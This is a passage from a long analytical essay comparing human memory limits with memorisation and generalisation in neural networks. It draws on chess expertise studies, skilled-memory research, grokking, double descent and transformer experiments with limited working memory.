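The results on load are compatible with those on Minesweeper. Load makes people search less, but a permanent limit on working memory can still influence how they search, as it did for the chess players who kept returning to a base position.

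These experiments don't rule out a more ambitious version of the argument, that a small working memory affects which procedures people acquire over a childhood or over many generations of evolution. A second task can't test this, because it takes working memory away for only a few seconds from an adult who learned her procedures with all of it available. She can only choose among methods she already has.

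Economides and colleagues found that a few hundred rounds of practice can remove the effect of memory load on planning. It would therefore be rash to assume that results from people's first hour at a task still hold after a lifetime of practice.

Comparing people with different working memory capacities comes closer to testing whether capacity shapes the methods people learn, because a person's capacity is fairly stable, so she had about the same capacity while she was learning. But people with a low capacity also learn methods from parents and teachers whose capacity may be higher, so their methods may not reflect their own limits.

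A better test would restrict memory while people are learning and then give them a new goal. Two groups could learn their way around an unfamiliar town, one of them while remembering digits. Both would then have to reach a new destination after a bridge had closed, with no digits to remember. If the group that had remembered digits found new routes more easily, that would support the argument. If it did worse, a small working memory would look more like an obstacle to learning general procedures than a reason to learn them.

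## Observation of experts and the size of human long-term memory

The argument about human limits assumes that a person cannot manage with a long list of special cases. Experts are a good test of this assumption because they have had years to build up such a list. Chess masters seem to know tens of thousands of specific patterns, although their working memory is no larger than anyone else's.

### What chess masters remember

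In the standard experiment, a player looks at a chess position for five seconds and then tries to set it up on an empty board. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. With positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

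Chase and Simon therefore concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces and held each group as one chunk, rather than having a better memory in general. They identified the chunks by timing the players, who put down a few pieces in quick succession and then paused for two seconds or more. The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three common types: chains of pawns, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

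Unexpectedly, the master also recalled more chunks than the others, nearly eight per position compared with five or six. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon attribute part of this to the size of the human hand. A player can pick up only about six pieces at once, so he has to pause partway through a large chunk to fetch more, and the researchers then count it as two. When players used a computer screen instead, they usually recalled three or four chunks, and the masters' chunks were larger. *Chunks in expert memory* compared real boards with screens directly, and in most cases players replaced no more than three chunks.

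Remembering a position is different from choosing a good move, but de Groot had already found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, while considering about as many or perhaps fewer. Chase and Simon inferred that a familiar pattern brings a good move to mind, which would make the pattern a heuristic. They thought practice had turned slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence about recall, because neither experiment showed which pattern prompted which move.

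### Fifty thousand patterns

The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, roughly as many as the words an educated adult knows. It dates from 1973 and is meant only as an order of magnitude. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought it far too high. If a player can use one pattern for both White and Black, and for any part of the board, she needs to store many fewer.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, defended the original figure. They pointed out that moving a group of pieces changes what the pieces can do. A white bishop on e3 with a pawn on d2 controls nine squares of an otherwise empty board. If the same pair stands on h7 and g6, the bishop controls only one.

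They then showed 25 players some positions in their original form and others with left and right swapped, which keeps every attack and defence intact but puts the pieces in unfamiliar places. Masters' recall fell from 77% to 63% on the swapped positions, and weaker players' recall fell too. Recall should not have changed if players stored only the relations between pieces. A computer program that stored each pattern with its exact location showed a similar drop of 11 percentage points, compared with an average of 10 for people.

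This is good evidence that much chess knowledge is tied to particular squares, but weaker evidence for the number 50,000. Swapping only the colours made no reliable difference to people's recall and very little to the program's, even though the program stored the two colours separately. So the experiment can't show whether players also store them separately, and Holding could still be right to halve the estimate.

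Gobet and Simon also corrected the famous result about scrambled boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), they collected earlier experiments and found that the strongest players had recalled more than the weakest in 12 of 13, the exception being Chase and Simon's study. The advantage is small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, goes with recalling about one more piece on a scrambled board and about five more on a real one. A large store of patterns would explain the small advantage, because a few familiar groups turn up on scrambled boards by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will recognise more of them.

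Later simulations used even larger stores. A program in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* learned 300,000 chunks, although this is the size of the program's store, not a count of the chunks any master knows.

Even that many patterns would take up little space. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting the colours separately, and 64 squares, so recording one piece and its location takes log2(12 × 64), or about 9.6 bits. A pattern of five pieces takes about 48 bits, and adding a suggested move from one square to another takes 12 more, for a total of about 60. Storing 50,000 patterns with a move for each therefore takes about 3 million bits, or 0.4 megabytes, and storing 300,000 takes a little over 2 megabytes. The table of next exits for a town with 1,000 places took about 2 million bits, so a chess master may store a list of special cases about as large as that table.

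### Using long-term memory as working memory

Long-term memory can also hold the details of a task while a person works on it. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, followed a student they called SF, whose memory was average at the start. For about an hour a day, several days a week, he listened to random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. After more than 250 hours, his span had grown from seven digits to about 80.

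SF was a keen long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began turning groups of digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups don't work as times, so he later added ages and dates. He remembered 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. He also learned a fixed plan for storing the groups and retrieving them in order, which Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure.

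SF stored the digits in long-term memory. At first he remembered almost nothing after a session, but by the end of his training he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard in the hour. His working memory had apparently not grown, since his span for random consonants was still about seven. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two other people with average spans who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits.

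In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch built a general theory of long-term working memory on cases like this. In this theory, an expert stores new information in long-term memory within seconds and keeps only a few cues in mind for retrieving it. This would explain why chess masters forget little of a position when they do another task before recalling it.

Gobet and Simon accept that experts store some new information quickly, but they object to the theory's account of chess, which gives players a retrieval structure with a place for each of the 64 squares. A master with such a structure should also remember scrambled boards well, but masters don't. Gobet and Simon propose templates instead. A template is a large pattern, typically a dozen pieces from a familiar opening, with empty slots for details that vary from game to game. In their model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while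 storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Learning the template itself may take hours.

On either theory, the limit of a few chunks restricts experts less than it seems to, but only within their field. SF needed hundreds of hours of practice to extend his memory for digits, and his memory for letters did not improve.

### From procedures to remembered answers

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), Gordon Logan proposed that people begin with a general procedure and come to rely on remembered answers as they practise. This shift is the opposite of what the argument about human limits predicts.

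One of his tasks was arithmetic with letters, such as judging whether A + 2 = C. A beginner counts two letters on from A, gets C and answers yes. Each time she solves the problem, she stores a separate memory of having done so. When it comes up again, she starts counting and also starts recalling the answer from those memories, and she uses whichever finishes first.

Suppose that counting takes 1.2 seconds and that retrieving any one memory takes between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest of N memories then takes, on average,

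0.5 + 2/(N + 1) seconds.

Retrieving the answer takes 1.5 seconds with one memory, so counting is usually faster. With nine memories, retrieval takes 0.7 seconds and is nearly always faster than counting. Further memories save little time, which matches how people improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

The theory predicts that practice with A + 2 will not help much with K + 2. Logan and Stuart Klapp tested this in 1991. At first, people took longer the further they had to count. After about a dozen sessions, the distance no longer affected how long they took with the letters they had practised, but they went back to counting when given new letters.

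The compact procedure is still useful because it can handle problems the person has never seen. But she only starts with it, and replaces it with a list of special cases once she has seen enough of them. Practice can probably also make the procedure itself faster, an effect Logan's theory leaves out.

### Practice also brings deeper planning

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that people look further ahead as they get better at a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible positions, so nobody can memorise them all. If experts relied only on stored patterns, they should need to look ahead less as they improve.

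The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model quickly evaluates a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap for the fourth. It then explores the most promising continuations, drops those that look bad, and sometimes misses a feature, as people do. Planning depth is the number of moves in the best line of play the model has found when it selects a move.

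Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They gained about 90 Elo points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' judgement of positions became slightly worse. Among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a phone app, depth rose by a little less than one move. These players also got better at judging positions, perhaps because they had started out worse.

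The estimated depth of four to six moves is higher than players report. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled. When the researchers made it stop sooner, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice. Players also moved faster by the later sessions, so taking more time does not explain their deeper planning.

Better players were also more accurate at reconstructing the features that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that someone who recognises these features quickly can examine more positions per second, and so look further ahead. Recognising patterns would then make search easier instead of replacing it. In Chase and Simon's similar account of chess, a player recognises a pattern that brings a move to mind, imagines the position after that move, and uses the patterns in that position to find the next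 one.

The results may not carry over to masters. Gobet and Waters (2023) call the game relatively simple in *Searching for answers*, and it has few features to learn. Playing 100 games is also very little practice compared with the roughly 10,000 hours that chess mastery is often said to take. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts to gain more from specialised knowledge in chess and Go. But their results count against the idea that a person must choose between a broad store of heuristics and goal-directed search, because practice seems to improve both.

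### Megabytes, synapses and weights

Measuring the whole of a person's long-term memory is much harder. One approach is to estimate how much information people have demonstrably learned. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019), Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi did this for an adult's knowledge of English. Their best guess was about 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of it, 12 million bits, is for the meanings of 40,000 words, at 300 bits per word. The sounds of the words add about 400,000 bits, and grammar adds fewer than 1,000. The figure for meanings is very uncertain, so the total is too.

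Language is only part of what people know. In 1986, Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments on learning and forgetting that an adult retains about a billion bits (125 megabytes) in total.

Language models seem to have far more capacity. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion. Companies generally don't disclose the sizes of the leading closed models. If a weight can store a few bits, as training experiments suggest, a trillion weights can store a few trillion bits, thousands of times Landauer's figure.

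Another approach is to count the parts of the brain that change when a person learns. These are mainly synapses, the connections between neurons, and a common rough estimate is 100 trillion. By this measure the brain is a hundred times larger than Kimi K2.

| Store | Size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chess patterns, with a move for each | 3 million bits | Bits needed to write them down |
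| An adult's knowledge of English | 12.5 million bits | Information learned |
| Everything an adult has retained (Landauer) | About 1 billion bits | Information learned |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights | Adjustable numbers |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion weights | Adjustable numbers |
| Human brain | About 100 trillion synapses | Connections between neurons |

The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions because the first measures what a person has learned and the second measures the physical parts available for storing it. A person may have learned little and still have plenty of unused storage. The argument about human limits holds only if that storage is full, and Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is no evidence that it is.

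We also cannot simply compare synapses with weights. A weight is a single number, while a synapse's effect depends on its recent activity and the chemicals around it, so it may take many weights to match one synapse. But synapses are noisy, which limits how precisely each one can store information.

The two systems also use their parts differently. A language model applies the same weights to every token in a text, so it can use them to recognise a word anywhere in that text. The brain cannot move a synapse from place to place, so it needs separate synapses for different parts of the visual field. It also uses a large share of its synapses for seeing, balance and movement, which a text model doesn't have to do. A ratio of 100 to 1 in parts could therefore mean a much larger or much smaller ratio in usable storage.

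### Brains as the larger networks

Gwern (2024) reverses the usual contrast between brains and language models in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He proposes that brains are over-parameterised, meaning that they have far more adjustable parts than they need to fit what they learn, while language models are small for the amount they know.

He starts from a puzzle about GPT-3, whose size he rounds to 0.1 trillion weights, a thousandth of his very loose figure for the brain. If each synapse is equivalent to many weights, the ratio is even smaller. Yet GPT-3 seems to know at least a hundred-thousandth of what a person knows, so either brains waste most of their capacity or they use it for something other than storing facts. He adds that some children develop surprisingly well after losing half of their brain, which suggests that brains have spare capacity.

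Gwern suggests that the brain uses its size to generalise, learning from a small and varied set of experiences in large, erratic steps. Such a learner would perform badly for a long time and remember few details, but would eventually settle on solutions that work in many situations. A language model takes smaller steps through far more text, and ends up with many facts but less reliable general skills. This would explain why people forget most of their childhood, while a model can memorise whole pages after seeing them once.

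If he is right, people have general procedures because their long-term store is so large, which is the reverse of the argument about human limits. But he rates the proposal "unlikely". It treats synapses as if they were weights and relies on an impression of how much GPT-3 knows. It also needs to be tested by training a network with several trillion weights for relatively few, very large steps, an experiment he describes but has not run. Still, the proposal would explain why people have an enormous number of synapses yet a poor memory for facts.

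### Room to store and time to learn

People can hold much less working state than models can. Even SF could hold only about 80 digits, and only after two years of practice, while a model can take in a million tokens on any subject. A similar contrast in long-term storage is doubtful. A model contains more facts than any person, but chess masters store tens of thousands of specialised patterns, and no one has shown that they run out of room.

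People do lack time to learn special cases. In Gobet and Simon's model, a new chunk takes about eight seconds to store. At that rate, the driver in the town with 100 places could learn its 200 roads in about 27 minutes, but would need 22 hours to learn the 9,900 entries in the table of next exits. In a town with 1,000 places, the roads would take about four and a half hours and the table more than 2,200 hours. These figures ignore forgetting and assume that she meets every case, so the real times would be longer.

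A chess master has time to learn patterns in this way. At eight seconds each, 50,000 patterns take 111 hours, a small part of the years she spends on the game. Most people spend that much time on few subjects, if any, and for the rest they need methods that work after a few examples. Griffiths described this limit on experience. A language model is trained on far more special cases than a person encounters, so it may well learn more heuristics, whatever the size of its context window.

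## Training experiments that limit what a network can store

Researchers can easily test whether limiting a neural network's long-term storage makes its methods more general. They train the same design with more or fewer weights, or give it more data than it can hold. They can't do the equivalent with people, because they can't shrink a person's long-term memory. If a large long-term store lets a system rely on special cases, networks with more weights than they need should memorise their training data, while networks with too few weights to do so should learn general rules. Small networks trained on artificial tasks often fit this prediction. The pattern is much less clear for language models, partly because even billions of weights are too few to hold the text they train on.

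### How many bits a weight can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression, because a model's output does not show whether it was memorised. A model that correctly gives the value of 2^100, for example, may have seen the answer or worked it out. A language model gives each token a probability p, and an efficient code can store that token in −log2(p) bits, so a passage takes few bits if the model gives its tokens high probabilities. Some of this saving comes from general knowledge of the language. To remove that part, the paper compares the model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model being tested, the tested model holds 50 bits about that particular passage.

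The researchers first trained networks on strings of random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it held 64 × log2(2,048) = 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount a network memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Giving each weight 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision stored no data.

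Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight. They trained networks on biographies of invented people and calculated the fewest bits that could hold the facts each network had learned. A date of birth, for example, takes 16 bits, because there were 67,200 possible dates. The estimates differ because Morris and colleagues count anything that helps a network predict an exact string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, which a network can also use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks reached 2 bits per weight only when they were trained on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit.

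At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which here means 20 billion tokens. The model then has room for 0.18 bits per token. If each token contains 3 bits that can't be predicted from general knowledge of the language, the training set contains 60 billion bits of detail, about 17 times as much as the model can hold. Developers often train on far more text than this rule suggests. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, which leaves room for about 0.002 bits per token.

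A language model can run short of storage even when its capacity is enormous, because it has so much to learn. As Gwern proposed, people may instead have a lot of room and relatively little experience to fill it.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on samples of ordinary text. The networks memorised the passages in small samples and predicted new text badly. When a sample contained more than a network could store, the network memorised less about each passage and predicted new text better. One explanation they suggest is that a network that can't store every passage separately has to share information between them. With the largest samples, the networks completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen.

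### General rules first, memorised examples later

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) followed networks through training and found that they started to generalise before they filled up with memorised examples, although the results above could suggest the opposite order. They invented a language with 60 words in six groups of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of the groups A to E, in that order, with a word from the sixth group at the beginning or end. That allows 2,000,000 sentences, so a network that has learned only the grammar needs log2(2,000,000) = 20.9 bits per sentence. A network that treats all 60 words as equally likely needs 6 × log2(60) = 35.4 bits. A network that averages fewer than 20.9 bits on its training sentences must have memorised something about them.

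All three networks first approached 20.9 bits on both training sentences and new ones. The smallest stayed there. Over a million training steps, the two larger networks began to memorise the training sentences and got worse at new ones, and the largest changed the most. Spare weights led to memorising only after the networks had learned the general rule and gone over the same sentences many times.

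The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues compared networks that had trained for a long time on samples of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues compared early and late stages of training on the same sentences.

### When a list of tasks stops working

A network can also memorise whole tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that networks switch from relying on memorised tasks to using a general solution when their training is varied enough.

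A simplified version of their task involves taxi fares. Each firm charges a fixed rate per kilometre, and the network sees a few trips with one firm before it predicts the fare for another. It can memorise the rate of every firm in its training data and work out which one fits, or it can estimate the rate from the trips themselves. Suppose it has trained on two firms, which charge £1 and £2 per kilometre, and then meets a third, which charged £6 for 2 km and £12 for 4 km. With the list, it settles on £2 and predicts £20 for a 10 km trip. The general method, called ridge regression, estimates the rate as

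(2 × 6 + 4 × 12) / (2² + 4² + 0.25) = 2.96

and predicts £29.60, which is close to the true fare of £30. The 0.25 allows for random variation in the fares.

Each task in the actual experiment had eight numbers to estimate instead of one rate. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they used the list, and did badly on new tasks. Networks trained on more tasks came closer to ridge regression. For the main network, the turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training examples made it behave more like the list when the number of tasks was below that point, and more like ridge regression when the number was above it. The shift toward ridge regression happened even though the list would have scored better on the training tasks.

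A smaller network switched earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold, as you would expect if extra weights help a network keep using a list, but making the main network wider had no effect.

The main network probably did not run out of storage. A network of its design has about 1.6 million weights, enough to store 5.7 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight. A list of 16,384 tasks, with eight numbers per task and 10 bits per number, takes only 1.3 million bits. Using the list may have been harder than storing it. The network had only eight layers in which to compare the examples with thousands of tasks, so it may have run short of computation or working state before storage.

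Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They studied three kinds of task, including the one Raventós and colleagues used, and modelled a network's predictions as a weighted average of what the two methods would predict. The log odds in favour of memorising are

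γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where N is the amount of training so far and ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and general methods, which the researchers estimated by compressing code and data for each. The constant β reflects how strongly the network avoids complexity, and γ and α describe how quickly it learns from evidence.

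Early in training the second term is larger, so the network uses the simpler general method. The first term grows with training and may eventually exceed the second. Suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 1 and the second term is 100. The network switches to memorising when √N = 100, at N = 10,000. If a longer list of tasks doubles the second term to 200, the switch comes four times later, at N = 40,000. Longer training can therefore make a network lose a general solution, but more varied tasks delay this more than in proportion to their number.

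The formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, with three constants fitted for each setting. Wider networks had a smaller β and memorised more, which supports the idea that a large storage capacity weakens the pressure to generalise. But Wurgaft and colleagues estimated β from the networks' behaviour, so the formula describes the effect of width without explaining it. They also chose tasks with only two plausible methods.

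When data are scarce, pressure for a short description can favour a narrow heuristic over a more general rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its errors. If a shortcut takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, and a more reliable rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1, the totals are equal at 900 / 0.4 = 2,250 examples. With fewer examples, the shortcut has the smaller total. In the paper's experiments, neural networks moved from shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

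### Grokking

In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that a small network could memorise its training examples, fail on other examples for a long time, and then learn to solve those too if training continued. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The small network that learned a trigonometric method for adding numbers showed grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two circuits, or sets of connections that each carry out a particular calculation, compete inside the network. The memorising circuit forms quickly. The general circuit forms more slowly but can give equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Memorising more training examples requires larger weights, while the general circuit already handles them, so above a critical number of examples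 the network should favour the general circuit.

They used this account to predict that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough set of examples. Nobody had reported this effect before, and it appeared when they tested for it. Near the critical number of examples, networks improved late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy on new examples.

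This account resembles the compression argument, with the size of the weights in place of description length. Some later results cast doubt on it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that grok without weight decay, and even while their weights are growing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes small subnetworks that generalise faster than full networks whose weights have the same overall size. In support of the account, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width all grokked at a similar weight size. Weight decay seems to be one way to bring about grokking, but it is not necessary.

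Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether networks memorise first whenever they have room to do so. Their networks learned division with numbers that wrap around at a prime, such as 113. For this prime, the training set has 6,328 examples, and memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits. The networks held 0.785 bits per weight, so about 55,000 weights should be enough. Yet networks above this size could still generalise straight away. They consistently memorised first and grokked later only at even larger sizes.

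Speed explains this better than storage alone. When the researchers replaced the correct answers with random ones, a network needed roughly

12 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data to memorise them, where f is the fraction of its capacity that the answers would fill. That is about 3,100 passes if they would fill half of it, but only 37 if they would fill a tenth. A large network memorises first because it can do so before it finds the general method. The size at which memorising became faster closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high. In the runs that grokked, spare weights delayed the general solution without preventing it.

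Memorising can also involve a general procedure. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained networks on random binary strings and found that they memorised new strings faster as training went on. Experiments on one-layer networks suggest that these networks learn reusable ways of directing attention that make later strings easier to store.

### Larger models and simpler solutions

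Something similar may happen in language models. People who learn that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight things with made-up names and arranged them in nested groups by shared properties. They then mixed sentences about them into the continued training of models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. One property appeared with only one member of a pair, and they measured how strongly the model predicted it for the other.

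The larger models tended to extend the property less, and among the models whose speeds the researchers compared, the larger ones memorised the facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that small models cannot store each fact quickly enough and therefore rely on the groups. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that a large store reduces the pressure to generalise, though it comes from a tiny set of facts that the models saw in every batch for 5,000 training steps. However, models that had already trained on more ordinary text generalised better.

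Double descent is evidence against a simple rule that more weights mean more memorising. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, adding weights to a network first reduces its errors on new data, then increases them as the network becomes able to fit every training example. If the network gets larger still, the errors can fall again. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can usually pass through ten noisy points in only one way, and it may swing wildly between them. A curve with 1,000 can pass through them in countless ways, and training may favour a smooth one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent with simple linear models, so the effect is not peculiar to neural networks.

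Morris and colleagues found that networks did worst on new data when the training set roughly matched their capacity. A network may therefore generalise well because it has far too few weights to memorise its data, or because it has many more than memorising requires.

Larger models may find simpler solutions. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's description length independently of its number of weights. A student model generates candidate passages, and a teacher model selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the same untrained student and the same sequence of random numbers can rebuild the trained student from a record of these selections. The record is short when the two models already assign similar probabilities to the passages.

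At the same level of performance, larger models had shorter descriptions, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found, using a different method, that larger models are easier to compress. Qiu and colleagues note that rebuilding a larger model also takes more computation, which may explain part of the reduction in length. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that a model with more weights must be using a longer list of special cases.

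Differences in repetition help to reconcile this with the experiments in which larger networks memorised more. Those networks usually saw the same examples or tasks many times, so they could reuse memorised answers. A model trained mostly on new text gains little from memorising passages it will not see again. Qiu and colleagues found that their guarantee of performance on new text was best after about one pass through 100 million tokens, and got worse with further passes.

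Larger models can also memorise more and perform better. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that larger diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, needed more training data before they switched from copying to generalising. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), larger models started memorising sooner, but their best output was closer to the true data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that larger language models reproduce more of their training data word for word, but a smaller share of this text is truly memorised. They could have predicted the rest from common phrases or similar passages.

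### General rules that involve no search

Like the trigonometric method for addition, the general solutions in these experiments do not involve planning a sequence of steps, so they would not help the commuter find another way to the office. Ridge regression uses a formula to compute an estimate from the examples. Learning which groups of words can follow each other, or which invented things share properties, takes no planning either.

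Hubinger and colleagues expected search to appear when tasks are varied and no simple rule covers them. The tasks in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues are varied, but one formula solves them all. A network trained on thousands of towns with regular grids might likewise learn the column-then-row rule, however few weights it had. To find routes in unfamiliar irregular towns, it would have to explore the map in some way, and both its weights and its working state would then limit it.

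## Training experiments that limit what a network can hold while working

A network's working state is its closest equivalent to human working memory, and researchers can shrink it without removing weights, for example by hiding earlier words from the network or deleting its notes partway through a problem. If a small working memory pushes people towards general procedures, a small working state should do the same to networks. Some small language models do learn grammar slightly better with limited memory. But networks that learn new tasks from examples need a large working state, and learning new tasks is a more general ability than following a grammar.

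### Starting small

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport suggested that children learn languages better than adults because they can take in less at once. A child who catches only a few words at a time may notice small regularities, such as word endings, that an adult misses while trying to follow the whole sentence. Psychologists call this the "less is more" hypothesis.

Jeffrey Elman tested a similar idea in 1993 with a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers forward from each word to the next. The network had to predict the next word in an invented language with sentences like "dogs who chase the cat run". To predict "run" and not "runs", it has to retain the information that "dogs" was plural. The network failed to learn the grammar when it had its full memory from the start. It succeeded when Elman wiped the carried numbers every three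 or four words at first, and then less and less often.

The result became famous, but Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no benefit from starting small in 1999. Their networks learned similar languages well with full memory and full sentences from the beginning. Starting small became a disadvantage as they made the languages more natural by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs.

### Growing and fading memory in transformers

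Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tried a growing memory in a small transformer. A transformer mixes in information from earlier tokens in different proportions, a step called attention. Mita and colleagues multiplied each token's proportion by

e^(−m × distance)

where distance is how many tokens back it is. On the first pass through the training text m was 1, which cut the influence of a token five places back, relative to the current one, to less than 1% of what it would otherwise have been. They then multiplied m by 0.6 after each pass, so by the tenth pass the same token kept about 95% of its influence.

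The researchers trained the four-layer network on either 5 million words of speech to children aged one to six or 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They then tested its grammar on thousands of sentence pairs, where guessing would score 50%. For example, they checked whether it gave "The lie on the foot is flat" a higher probability than "The lies on the foot is flat".

| Memory during training | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
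|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Same limit throughout | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Growing | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinking | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The shrinking schedule is a useful check because it shows that changing the memory is not enough and the order matters. But the averages combine large gains and large losses. After training on speech to children, the network with growing memory scored 94% on sentences where a word such as "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence, compared with 72% for full memory. On sentences that leave out a repeated word, such as "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more", it scored 43%, which is worse than guessing, while full memory scored 73%. Mita and colleagues suspect that such sentences need a lot of memory from the start. All four versions stayed close to 50% on agreement between subject and verb, so none had learned this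 basic rule of English.

In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (2025), Thamma and Heilbron kept the limit fixed instead. Their transformers had 13.7 million weights and trained on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age five or twelve, respectively. In the first version, memory began to fade from the most recent token. This made the networks worse, and they produced many spelling mistakes, since a word can span several tokens. Thamma and Heilbron then let the networks keep the last five to ten tokens (about three to seven words) perfectly before the fading began.

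With this buffer, the limited networks beat the ones with perfect memory. Their grammar scores were 1.0 percentage point higher with the smaller training set and 2.3 points higher with the larger one. They also predicted new text slightly better. In one comparison on the smaller set, they gave the correct token a probability about 1.4% higher on average, for example 0.507 instead of 0.500. Two runs differ by about that much by chance, but the effect is believable because the researchers trained pairs of networks from identical starting points, and the limited one consistently did better.

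The improvement has two plausible explanations. Most grammatical relationships connect words that are close together, and a network whose memory fades has this fact built in, while a network without fading memory has to learn it from data. Alternatively, the fading may force the network to replace exact words with something more abstract, such as "the subject was plural". Only the second explanation would support the argument about human limits, and Thamma and Heilbron say their results can't distinguish the two. They expect the benefit to shrink with billions of words of training text, because a network can then learn that nearby words matter most.

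Limiting memory did not make the networks better at predicting human reading times. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so a network that predicts words as people do should also predict where they slow down. Thamma and Heilbron's limited networks did this less well than the ones with perfect memory. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried several other limits, including some where how much the network forgets of a word depends on the words that have come since. They used networks of two and four layers, trained on up to 2 billion tokens. No limit significantly improved the match with people's reading times, although some schedules that changed the limit during training raised grammar scores.

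A large working state seems to change how a model reads. Most people stumble over "The old man the boat" because they take "the old man" as the subject and have to start again when no verb follows. Language models show only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, suggest that models may have enough memory to consider several readings at once. A reader with less memory has to commit to one reading and go back if it fails, much as chess players return to a base position.

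### Learning a new task takes room

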